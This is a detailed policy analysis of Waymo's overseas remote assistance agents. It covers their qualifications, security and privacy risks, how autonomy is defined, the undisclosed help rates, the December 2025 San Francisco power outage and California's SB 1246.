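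Carter's point about signs and traffic law is stronger. People drive on the right in both countries, and the octagonal stop signs are similar. But Philippine warning signs are generally red-bordered triangles, while American ones are yellow diamonds, and Philippine speed limits are in kilometres per hour. An agent could learn these differences in a few hours.

Unfamiliar traffic rules are harder for the agents. A driver from Manila may never have had to stop for the folding stop arm on a school bus, or used a central lane reserved for left turns from both directions. Waymo says it teaches such rules, but it has published no test results to show how well the agents have learned them.

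### How the other companies hire

The six other companies' letters set out their own rules, though not all in the same detail.

| Company | Driving licence | Drug and alcohol checks | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Philippines) | Philippine; five years' clean record | At hiring, on suspicion, and 45% of agents at random each quarter | Nine-hour shifts |
| Aurora | US; five years' driving history and a clean record | At hiring and on suspicion | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
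| May Mobility | US; driving record check | Questionnaire and manager's check before each shift; no testing mentioned | 7 hours 45 minutes, including 80 minutes of breaks |
| Motional | US, with a few exceptions | Possible testing after signs of impairment | Not given |
| Nuro | US; clean record | Regular testing modelled on federal transport rules | Not given |
| Tesla | US, held for at least three years; clean record | At hiring, at random, on suspicion and after accidents | 7.5 hours of active work; at most five days in a row |
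| Zoox | Valid licence; driving record check | At hiring | Not given, but with regular breaks |

Waymo's rules compare well with those of other companies, except on the licence. Besides Waymo, only Nuro and Tesla describe routine drug testing after hiring, and neither says how many staff it tests. Motional is the only company to say how long its training takes, about 60 days. Zoox says its training meets a requirement of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, so at least one state already sets some rules for this work.

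Interiano said Aurora asks for an American licence so that it can check applicants' driving records and exclude those with serious offences. A Philippine licence can serve the same purpose if Philippine records are equally complete. Tesla tries to choose people who already know the local driving laws, which a Philippine licence cannot show.

Motional exempts a limited number of staff who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. Markey's office mentioned this only in an endnote, where it called the exception "markedly different from Waymo's policy". The two policies do differ in scale, and Motional's staff in Las Vegas have probably seen plenty of American traffic. But the exception is sensible because a remote assistant needs to know the rules of the road and can do so without being physically able to drive.

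### What an American licence would add

Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one because the rules of the road vary by location. The rules also vary within the United States. To get an American licence, a driver typically has to pass a short written test on one state's rules, an eye test and a brief driving test. Many people take these tests as teenagers and never repeat them.

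Texas requires oncoming drivers to stop for a stopped school bus on a street like East Oltorf, but California's vehicle code exempts them on roads with two or more lanes in each direction. Waymo operates in both states, so an agent who had learned the rule for a California licence could give the wrong advice in Texas. Waymo also has to teach its agents in Michigan and Arizona other states' rules.

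States also let visitors drive on foreign licences. A tourist from Manila can drive a rental car in Los Angeles on a Philippine licence, so it is odd to treat that licence as inadequate for someone who only advises a car. Critics could fairly reply that the tourist drives one car for a week or two. An agent who answers ten requests an hour, the illustrative rate used earlier, advises cars 400 times in a 40-hour week, so misunderstanding one rule could affect driving on many streets.

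France requires licences for work of this kind, so there is a precedent for asking advisers to hold a driving licence. A summary by the French transport directorate, DGITM (2024), quotes an ordinance under which anyone who intervenes remotely must have authorisation and hold a licence for that category of vehicle. Such interventions can include telling the system to choose or change a planned route. The quoted rule does not specify which country must have issued the licence.

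If the law treated the agents as drivers, as Koopman argues it might, they would legally need a licence to do the job, in addition to its value as evidence of competence. Requiring an American licence would also come close to banning the overseas work, because states generally issue ordinary licences only to their own residents. People who want such a ban can argue for it directly, but if the aim is only to ensure competence, it would make more sense to have every agent, in Michigan or Manila, pass a written test on the rules of each state whose streets they advise on.

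### Are Waymo's own certificates better?

Waymo certifies agents for the specific work they do. An agent who will interpret construction sites must practise on recordings of them, pass a test on that type of request and retake it within six months. No state's driving test includes reading a scene from several cameras or proposing a path to a computer. If Waymo runs its tests honestly and sets the standard high enough, passing them should predict good advice better than holding an American licence does.

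That condition matters because Waymo and its vendors decide who passes and need enough certified agents to keep the service running. A driving examiner works to a public standard and does not have to staff the service. Waymo's American centres have the same weakness, and an outside examiner could fix it without any workers being relocated.

McNamara also wrote that Waymo "imposes instant decertification for mistakes" and requires remedial training before an agent can return. The policy presumably covers only serious errors, or only those that Waymo finds. If it covered every mistake, the 118 wrong answers a week in the earlier illustration, spread over some 294 agents, would mean that each agent lost certification about every two and a half weeks.

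A strict penalty could also discourage agents from reporting errors that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, and after a mistake it looks for faults in its tools as well as in the person. McNamara described no comparable protection for Waymo's agents, although one may exist.

An agent in Novi wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. Waymo's rules required the agent to have a driving licence and a certificate for that type of question. If the agent had both, they were not enough to prevent a simple error.

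### The TÜV SÜD audit

Waymo's best evidence from outside the company is a 2025 audit by the German firm TÜV SÜD. Waymo (2025) announced the result in November, along with a separate audit of how it builds the formal argument that its cars are safe. TÜV SÜD reviewed the remote assistance programme's training and working practices, and spent several days watching the work at one site. According to McNamara, it also examined cybersecurity and whether the agents' activities count as remote assistance or remote driving.

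TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC's 2023 best practice on remote assistance, which sets out training "to be considered". A company can follow this guidance closely and still have agents who make too many mistakes.

Waymo evidently commissioned the audit, which Peña called "a fundamental part of our safety strategy", but the company has not disclosed the terms. Companies commonly pay for their own certification, so this is not a serious weakness. TÜV SÜD had already reviewed Waymo's work with the emergency services. When Waymo (2024) announced that review, it quoted its head of safety best practices as saying that the company "has spent years informing industry best practices". If those include the guidance on remote assistance, Waymo helped to shape the standard it later met.

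Neither the announcement nor McNamara's letter gives error rates, compares the American and Philippine centres or identifies the site that TÜV SÜD visited. If that site was in Arizona or Michigan, the auditors may never have watched the Philippine agents at work. The wrong answer from Novi came about two months after the announcement. It does not contradict the audit's finding, which concerned procedures and is only weak evidence that individual answers are correct.

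SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, published on 25 August 2026, is a more relevant standard because it deals specifically with how companies train, qualify and assess remote assistants. The 2025 audit predates it. A new audit against that guidance, with a visit to a Philippine centre and error rates for both countries, would do far more to settle the dispute over qualifications than knowing which government issued an agent's licence.

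## Security and privacy across borders

Agents who have passed every test can still misuse their access, or someone else can take it from them. Markey warned that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". He was also concerned about cyberattacks, weaker foreign laws and the transfer of video and sound from inside the cars. Carter worried that workers with no allegiance to the United States would never face the consequences of a reckless decision. He asked whether foreign staff could access recordings of passengers.

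### What an intruder could do with an agent's account

An intruder who took over an agent's account could watch video from a car, respond to its requests for help and suggest paths, but could not steer, brake or accelerate it. The intruder also could not choose which car to target, because Waymo's system assigns each request to an agent.

The main danger is a deliberate lie about what a sign or signal means, because the car is less able to check that than it is to check a suggested path. An intruder could repeat the East Oltorf Street mistake on purpose and send a car past a stopped school bus.

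This falls short of Markey's description, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose attackers seized both Philippine centres while about 35 agents were on duty, and each agent's account received ten requests an hour, the illustrative rate used earlier. The attackers could answer 350 requests an hour from a fleet of 3,000 cars, so an average car would consult them about once every nine hours. They could still cause serious harm before Waymo cut them off.

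The attackers could also leave requests unanswered, so that stopped cars would block the streets. Waymo's system reassigns work after an outage, but it might not recognise an outage if a seized centre kept accepting requests. McNamara did not say how Waymo would detect such a seizure.

The accounts whose powers come closest to driving belong to Waymo's Event Response Team and Tesla's remote operators, all of whom are in the United States. An attacker who wanted to move a car directly would find those accounts more useful than one in the Philippines.

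An attacker who got from an agent's computer into the systems that update the cars' software could do far more damage. Any centre connected to those systems carries this risk. McNamara wrote that agents cannot reach the systems that enforce their certification, but he did not describe how Waymo separates the agents' network from the rest of the company's. Motional told Markey that it divides its remote assistance communications into segments, a common way to stop an intruder from moving through a network.

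### How Waymo protects the accounts

Waymo encrypts all communications between its cars and its support systems, so anyone who tapped a cable under the Pacific should see only scrambled data. Each end of the connection also proves its identity to the other (mutual authentication), which makes it hard to pose as a car or a remote assistance centre.

Agents sign in with hardware-backed multi-factor authentication, which typically requires a security key or a chip in the computer as well as a password, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to sign in. Agents work only on company devices, which Waymo manages and monitors, and each device must pass a cryptographic identity check before it can join the company's network.

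The limits on each account also help, since an intruder using the account of someone certified only to check for dirty seats should not be able to suggest a path round a lorry. Waymo also bans personal electronic devices from the operations floor and controls entry with badges.

These protections are sensible, and most work equally well in Manila and Michigan. Other companies use similar ones. Tesla also requires hardware-based sign-in, and May Mobility authenticates both ends of its connections. But McNamara described only the design of Waymo's defences. He did not say how well they had withstood attacks, and he gave no detailed cybersecurity findings from TÜV SÜD's audit.

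Physical security depends more on location. An armed group or a corrupt police unit could force agents to sign in despite badges and locked doors, and the local authorities would have to respond. Markey gave no example of such an attack on a Philippine outsourcing centre. Waymo could presumably disable the agents' accounts from the United States, but McNamara did not say how quickly.

### Bribery and coercion

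Secure sign-in does not stop a dishonest agent, who already has permission to use the system and could give the same false answers as an intruder. Waymo would probably detect repeated sabotage through its logs and sample reviews, but a single false answer would look much like an honest mistake.

Workers are probably more tempted to sell information than to sabotage a car. In 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' data. Reuters linked part of the breach to an Indian centre run by TaskUs, which may also be Waymo's Philippine vendor. An employee there had photographed her work computer with her phone. Waymo bans personal devices, which guards against this method if supervisors enforce the ban.

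Low pay may make agents easier to bribe. A $5,000 bribe is nearly a year's pay at the top of the range that TaskUs advertised for Philippine call-centre work, but about six and a half weeks' pay for an American agent earning $40,000. This gap is a reason to worry about location, even if Waymo's Philippine agents earn somewhat more than the advertised range.

Carter's point about allegiance is weaker, because McNamara mentioned no test of loyalty for agents in either country, and a criminal gang could also threaten an agent's family in Michigan. Location matters more if the threat comes from a government, because Philippine authorities have power over agents in the Philippines that they lack over agents in Arizona.

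### What agents can see and hear

In its privacy policy of 25 August, Waymo (2026) states that it records video inside its cars during trips, but records sound only during calls with Rider Support, its customer service team, or when a rider turns on the microphones. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* list uses for the cabin cameras, including checking that cars are clean, finding lost property, helping in emergencies and enforcing the rules.

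The policy does not specify what remote assistance agents can see. McNamara's letter provides the best clue, because it lists "vehicle occupancy or cleanliness checks" among their simplest tasks. An agent would almost certainly need a picture of the cabin to do either, and an occupancy check will show anyone still in the car.

McNamara did not say whether agents receive live video or a still image, or whether they can look inside during a trip. He also did not say which country's agents do these checks, though agents in the Philippines probably do some of them. Nothing in his letter suggests agents can listen to passengers. According to Motor1's *How Do They Know?*, Waymo says it does not listen to conversations or use facial recognition to identify riders.

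Waymo could avoid much of the concern by not letting these agents see or hear inside the cabin. Motional's agents have no access to interior cameras, sensors or sound, and Zoox told Markey that its agents cannot see riders' personal information. Waymo could have American staff check the cabins instead, or have software check them and send only the doubtful cases to a person.

Rider Support raises larger privacy questions than remote assistance does. Motor1 reported that support staff can review cabin video when the system flags a possible rule violation, and can sometimes end the trip. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from a car. Waymo disabled the car and alerted the police. Neither McNamara's letter nor the privacy policy gives the location of Rider Support staff,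 so Carter's question about foreign access to recordings remains unanswered.

Carter was also concerned about cars that pass federal facilities and defence sites. The exterior cameras matter more for this concern, and agents in the Philippines certainly see live video from them. An agent sees only the surroundings of a car that has sent a request for help, most of which any passer-by could photograph. Someone who collected video from the whole fleet would learn much more, but that would take a much larger breach than the misuse of one account.

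Keeping the work in the United States would not prevent snooping. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees, including some in California, had shared private images recorded by customers' cars. The better protection is to limit what any agent can see and how long the company keeps it. Markey asked Waymo about data retention, but McNamara did not say how long the company keeps data. May Mobility told him that once a session ends, it does not keep the raw data streamed to its agents.

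### Which country's law applies

Markey's office warned that overseas centres may be subject to foreign laws "rather than U.S. cybersecurity and data-protection requirements", but U.S. and Philippine laws can both apply.

The Data Privacy Act of 2012, the main Philippine privacy law, largely exempts personal information that a company lawfully collected from residents of another country and sent to the Philippines for processing. The exemption helps the country's outsourcing industry because foreign clients can mostly follow the rules they already know. The act's implementing rules still require firms that process such data to keep it secure.

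American law applies to Waymo wherever its agents work. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and California requires businesses to bind their service providers by contract. Waymo's policy requires its service providers to follow its instructions and keep information confidential. Waymo has not published its contracts with the Philippine vendors, so outsiders cannot check what penalties they contain.

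Waymo's privacy policy does not mention the Philippines. Waymo warns Canadian riders that foreign governments may be able to access information held abroad, and it offers European riders copies of the standard contract clauses that protect their data. It gives American riders no similar warning. Waymo could fix this by adding a sentence that names the countries where staff may view riders' data.

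Someone injured after an agent gave bad advice would normally sue Waymo, whether the agent was in Manila or Novi. Companies can sometimes avoid liability for a contractor's mistakes, but Waymo would probably struggle to, since it directly supervises the work and its own car acted on the advice. Waymo's terms may require passengers to use arbitration, wherever the agent works.

Carter's argument is stronger for individual workers, but he overstated it when he wrote that they "are not subject to U.S. jurisdiction". American hacking law covers attacks from abroad on computers in the United States. The two countries have had an extradition treaty since 1996, but it applies only to conduct that is a serious crime in both. In 2000 Philippine prosecutors dropped their case against the suspected creator of the ILOVEYOU computer worm because the country had no suitable law against hacking. It has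 since passed one. It would be much harder to extradite an agent for a reckless answer than for deliberate sabotage.

Distance also makes it harder to investigate honest mistakes. An American court can order an agent in Michigan to testify, but it would generally need help from the Philippine authorities to question a Filipino agent in Manila. Waymo's logs should record the agent's answer but may not record the reason for it, which is still unknown in the case of the agent in Novi.

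### The connected-vehicle rule

McNamara told Markey that Waymo "strongly supports" the US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, which addresses foreign technology in cars. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) explains that the department issued the rule because it feared foreign adversaries could steal data from cars or manipulate them remotely, much the same dangers that Markey described.

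The rule covers only two countries, China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia. The bureau chose them because their governments can compel companies to cooperate with the security services and because they play a growing role in the connected-vehicle industry. Its wider list of foreign adversaries also included Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, was not on the list.

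The prohibitions in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the government's online text of the rule, cover communications hardware and software in the car and the software that drives it. The rule also restricts sales and driverless services by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and most of the hardware restrictions with model year 2030.

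None of these prohibitions mentions remote assistance staff. As written, they might not stop an American company from using agents in Beijing, let alone Manila. Waymo's support for the rule is therefore little evidence of how secure its Philippine centres are.

Markey's evidence has a similar weakness. The only source he cited for the cybersecurity risks of overseas agents was an early notice for this same rule, which was about technology from foreign adversaries. The notice supports keeping remote assistance out of China much better than keeping it out of the Philippines. *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) reported on a draft bill of December 2026 that would also cover Iran and North Korea, but not the Philippines.

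### Known breaches

Neither Markey nor Carter cited a breach at any of Waymo's remote assistance centres, and McNamara reported none, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Markey asked Waymo to list crashes and near misses, but not hacks, leaks or workers dismissed for misusing data. Many American states require companies to notify people when information such as social security or bank account numbers leaks. These laws often don't cover ordinary video, so a leak of cabin images might never become public.

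## Is a car that asks for help autonomous?

In the dispute over Waymo's agents, the company and its critics often mean different things by "autonomous." Engineers call a car autonomous if it does all the driving and can stop safely by itself, so a Waymo car can qualify however often it asks for advice. Most other people probably judge autonomy by how often the service needs a person's help.

### What Level 4 requires

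Jeff Farrah, who runs a trade association whose members include Waymo, explained at the February hearing how the industry uses SAE's scale of automation (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026). At Level 2, which many ordinary cars offer, a person must supervise the software at all times. The association uses "autonomous" only for Levels 4 and 5, where the vehicle drives itself and no human is expected to supervise it.

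A Level 4 system has to do all the driving and reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop, by itself, but only within set conditions, such as a mapped area. Waymo's cars fit that description because nobody watches them continuously. A car can take advice from a person and still qualify as Level 4, a point Hawkins also made in reporting McNamara's letter.

In SAE's terms, a car that asks for help is still in autonomous mode, because the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving while the agent thinks. Koopman disagrees, and wrote that a car is not really in autonomous mode when it "phones a friend". He also called it nonsense to say that the car is responsible for its own driving, since a car is not a legal person. He is right about the law, but who answers for a mistake is a separate question from how much of the driving the software does.

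Smith has a stronger objection, because he relies on SAE's own definitions. He would class the car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for an answer. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

Smith did not know which of these things Waymo's cars do. Waymo (2026) partly answered him in a filing to California's regulator on 30 January. Cars that ask for confirmation at a dark traffic signal wait for an agent to reply, and during the December power cut in San Francisco some stayed at the junction until one did.

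Waymo's cars do not quite fit Level 3, because that level requires a person ready to take over the driving, and Waymo's agents cannot do that. J3016 also sets no minimum standard for where a car may stop, a gap Smith wants SAE to close. A car can therefore count as Level 4 even if it stops in the middle of a junction and blocks an ambulance.

In the everyday sense, whether a car is autonomous depends on how often people help it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help would weaken the companies' claims about autonomy, even if nobody steers the cars remotely. Miller thinks people should treat the partnership between humans and driverless cars as normal and talk about it openly. Koopman told Hawkins that all robotaxis will need human helpers for the foreseeable future. He sees no continuing independent oversight of whether Waymo does what it claims.

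Koopman and Miller agree that using remote helpers is not a scandal. Markey's office has a fair argument about frequent help, but it cannot show that the help is frequent because the companies would not tell the office how often it happens.

### Why the companies withhold the rate

None of the seven companies told Markey how often remote sessions occur or in what share of them human input changed the car's plan. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". Nuro and Zoox described when their cars ask for help but not how often. Tesla left the question out of its reply and gave trade secrets as a general reason for its omissions.

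May Mobility gave the best reason for not disclosing how often cars ask for help. It wrote that companies have no standard way of counting requests, so their figures are not comparable and could mislead. One company might count every request and another only those that a person answers. But regulators could solve this by writing a definition. California already has one for a related measure, the "stoppage event", which is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo reports these stops to the state every quarter but claims the data is confidential.

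McNamara gave two reasons for not disclosing figures on the cars' requests for help. He wrote that the raw number of requests "is not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, and that disclosing the figures would give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because if competitors could learn that much from the figures, regulators could presumably learn something from them too.

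His objection to counting raw requests is reasonable by itself, but Markey's second figure would have addressed it because it excludes requests that the car resolved alone and those where the answer made no difference.

Waymo also has a real commercial worry, because a rival that knew how often its agents answer could estimate what each ride costs to support. But Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, and it could keep that detail private while publishing one national average for the previous year. It is hard to see how publishing that average would cause the "significant and unfair competitive harm" that McNamara described.

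### What 70 agents could do in a week

The number of agents Waymo has on duty limits how much attention they can give its cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds a week (70 × 7 × 24 × 3,600). Spread over 400,000 trips and 4 million miles a week, that averages at most 106 seconds of an agent's time per trip, or 10.6 seconds per mile. Assuming the cars average 15 mph, a mile takes 240 seconds, so an agent could be attending to a car for at most 4.4 per cent of its driving time on average.

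Waymo's ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars is enough to rule out the idea that people in the Philippines are secretly driving the cars most of the time, as the website Human Progress concluded. Human Progress contrasted Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. That is a poor comparison, because the Chinese ratio reflects what regulators demanded and not necessarily what the cars needed.

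Human Progress also inferred that Waymo's system handles the vast majority of situations "without requesting human input", but the ratio cannot show this. The number of agents limits how many requests they can answer, not how many the cars send. For example, if the cars resolve nine in ten requests themselves, agents answer only one of every ten sent.

Even the number of answers could be almost anywhere below the ceiling, because it depends on how busy the agents are and how long each answer takes. Waymo has published neither. The following combinations all fit its figures.

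| Share of time agents are busy | Agent's time per answer | Answers per trip | Miles per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 seconds | 10.6 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 20 seconds | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 30 seconds | 0.7 | 14 |
| 5% | 30 seconds | 0.18 | 57 |

The top row is certainly too high. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, which spends time on collisions and towing, and some of the other agents' requests are about dirty seats. Agents also take breaks and wait for work. But the rows differ by a factor of 60, from an answer nearly every mile, which would mean the car relies heavily on people in the everyday sense, to one every 57 miles, which would mean it hardly relies on them. Waymo has published nothing to show which row is closest.

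The agents could be busy most of the time and still answer quickly. In a standard queueing model, 70 interchangeable agents who are busy 80 per cent of the time can pick up about 94 per cent of requests at once. Waymo's agents would have to be less busy than that to match this figure, because each can take only the kinds of request they are certified for.

### What Cruise and Motional disclosed

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, published its rate of remote assistance in November 2023, after allegations that its cars depended on frequent human help. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban environments. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes him as saying the rate was already low enough that reducing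 it further would save little money.

Gizmodo reported that Cruise's cars typically had a remote assistance session every four to five miles, and that Cruise said the cars often started one before it was certain they needed help. According to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

A staffing ratio can greatly overstate how much help cars receive. Cruise had enough assistants to attend to each car for 5 to 6.7 per cent of the time, but they actually did so for 2 to 4 per cent. Somebody who knew only the ratio and assumed that the assistants were always busy would have estimated at least 1.25 times the actual amount of help, and perhaps more than three times.

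At 15 mph, Cruise's 2 to 4 per cent is 4.8 to 9.6 seconds of help per mile, which is below Waymo's ceiling of 10.6. So Waymo's cars could be getting as much help per mile in 2026 as Cruise's did in 2023, though that would be surprising, because Waymo has fewer than half as many agents per car as Cruise had. McNamara also wrote that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but he didn't give the earlier or the current rate.

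When Cruise answered candidly, it drew headlines about robotaxis that rely on humans every few miles. That may help explain why seven companies declined to answer the same question in 2026.

Motional came closest to showing whether remote interactions had become less frequent, with its report that the share involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 to 6 per cent. Suppose its cars had 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. A fall to 6 per cent could mean that the total over the same distance dropped to about 11, if the other ten stayed the same, or rose to 1,500, if the 90 did. A drop is much more likely because Motional improved its software.

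### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The outage tested how much Waymo depends on its agents, because many cars requested help at once and there were too few agents to respond.

Waymo designs its cars to handle a dark signal on their own by treating it as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the cars may still ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, under a cautious rule the company adopted early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog.

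According to a timeline Waymo later gave the regulator, the company detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and for some hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back to its depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for help rose far above normal, and agents took longer to answer. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

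A queue can grow this suddenly even if demand rises moderately. Suppose 70 agents each take 20 seconds per answer, so they can handle 210 requests a minute, and they normally receive 168. If requests rise by a fifth, to 202, the agents can still keep up. If requests rise by half, to 252, the backlog grows by 42 a minute. After ten minutes, 420 cars are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait two minutes. In practice the queue would grow more slowly, because a stopped car doesn't reach new junctions. Waymo has not published its staffing for that day, so these figures are only an illustration.

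Before Waymo had explained the backlog, Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue could make delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so an agent might have to free one car before answering another. He also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or were rejecting everything the agents suggested. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. In its own account, Waymo mentions only the surge in requests.

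Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, since Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic signals going dark and the surge in requests for help. But the software also contributed, because the rule that made the cars ask for help was part of their design. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings said the episode highlighted the need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote assistance.

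Waymo wrote that more than 96 per cent of the long stops ended with the cars continuing, "driving fully autonomously". That is accurate in SAE's sense, but the figure includes any car that set off because an agent told it to, so it does not show how many could have continued without help. Waymo noted that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain whether the agent's help was necessary.

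### 1,500 cars and 53 minutes

People have since cited the power cut to argue for new laws, often with the wrong numbers. In *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, Senator Dave Cortese's office promotes a California bill by saying that the power cut "reportedly stalled approximately 1,500 Waymo vehicles" and that responders who tried to contact driverless car companies reportedly faced delays of up to 53 minutes.

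The figure of 1,500 cars is wrong. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and someone evidently mistook the stops for cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, made the same mistake. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages.

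Nobody outside Waymo seems to know how many different cars stalled. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company refused to give any figures at a regulatory conference on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo published the number of stops and the number of cars in the area, but not how many cars had stopped. Some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

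The 53-minute figure is accurate, but it is the length of a single phone call. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 31 calls from the city's emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours 36 minutes. The dispatcher on the 53-minute call was mostly on hold, and the other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes.

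The hotline is also separate from the queue of requests that the cars send, although the SFCTA reported that Waymo blamed the same surge for delays in both. The 53 minutes therefore do not measure how long any car waited for an agent, and Waymo has not published those waiting times. At the city's hearing on 2 March, it also declined to tell the supervisors, San Francisco's elected legislators, how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic.

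The city also recorded delays more serious than the time on hold. An ambulance dispatched at 5.14 p.m. came across a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5.32 p.m. the city sent firefighters to a working fire, and a Waymo car blocked one of the later units. A dispatcher who called the company about it was still on hold at 5.53 p.m., two minutes before Waymo suspended its service.

Overload does not explain every case. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units, well before the surge in requests.

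The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many other incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also warned that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

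Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two, but city records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars. A car may need only a few seconds of somebody's attention on an ordinary day, but that evening the service also needed tow trucks, dispatchers and firefighters, some of whom had more urgent work.

### What Waymo changed

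Waymo's main remedy was to make the cars request help less often. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there are prepared for dark traffic signals. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (reported by Wang). An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort operational problems by urgency.

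The change makes it harder to measure autonomy by how often the cars request help, because that rate partly depends on how cautious Waymo programs them to be. Fewer requests could mean that the software has improved, or only that the cars are programmed to proceed with less certainty. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage dark signals, though Waymo has not said how many followed an agent's confirmation. A useful public record would therefore include mistakes the cars made without requesting help, as well as the number of requests.

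At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines to assess conditions in San Francisco during an emergency. Jain replied that the agents' location "had no implications" in the power cut, according to KQED.

He is probably right about the delays. An extra tenth of a second in each direction cannot explain stops of two minutes or longer, and the shortage would have been the same with 70 agents in Arizona. A centre far from San Francisco also keeps its electricity when the city loses power, whether it is in Michigan or Manila.

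Waymo needed more agents at short notice. When requests surged at 5 p.m. that Saturday, it was 9 a.m. on Sunday in the Philippines. Waymo has not said how many extra agents it called in, from which country, or how long they took to start. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, could not tell the supervisors how many people it had since added to handle surges.

### Jams before and since

Similar failures had happened before December. In June 2025 San Francisco's dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Cortese's office says a driverless car became stranded near an active grass fire outside Redwood City that August. Nobody could redirect it, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it.

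*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported in July that traffic jams on Independence Day and malfunctions during power cuts had turned some people in the city against the cars. Holiday crowds and closed streets can cause jams even when there are enough agents, so the Independence Day jams are weaker evidence than the December backlog that the cars depend on remote agents.

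By August Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, where its cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Growth could make overloads of the remote agents more or less likely. If Waymo keeps hiring, a larger pool of agents can more easily absorb a surge in one city. But the cars share that pool, so a power cut in San Francisco could slow responses to cars in Phoenix. The fleet grew by about half between February and November, to 4,488 cars. If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty, each would support 64 cars, up from 43 in February.

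## What lawmakers have proposed and enacted

As of early December 2026, no American law clearly stops Waymo from using agents in the Philippines. California came closest with a bill that at first required remote assistants to be in the United States. The version that the governor signed on 30 September applies that rule only to remote drivers, and Waymo says it has none. A stalled bill in Congress would also require remote assistants to be in the country, but mainly for lorries and buses.

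### The March version of SB 1246

As amended on 24 March, Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, required remote assistants, remote drivers and the technicians who go out to stranded cars to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. The rule applied only to vehicles on California's roads, so Waymo could still have used Philippine agents for its cars in Phoenix, but not for those in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

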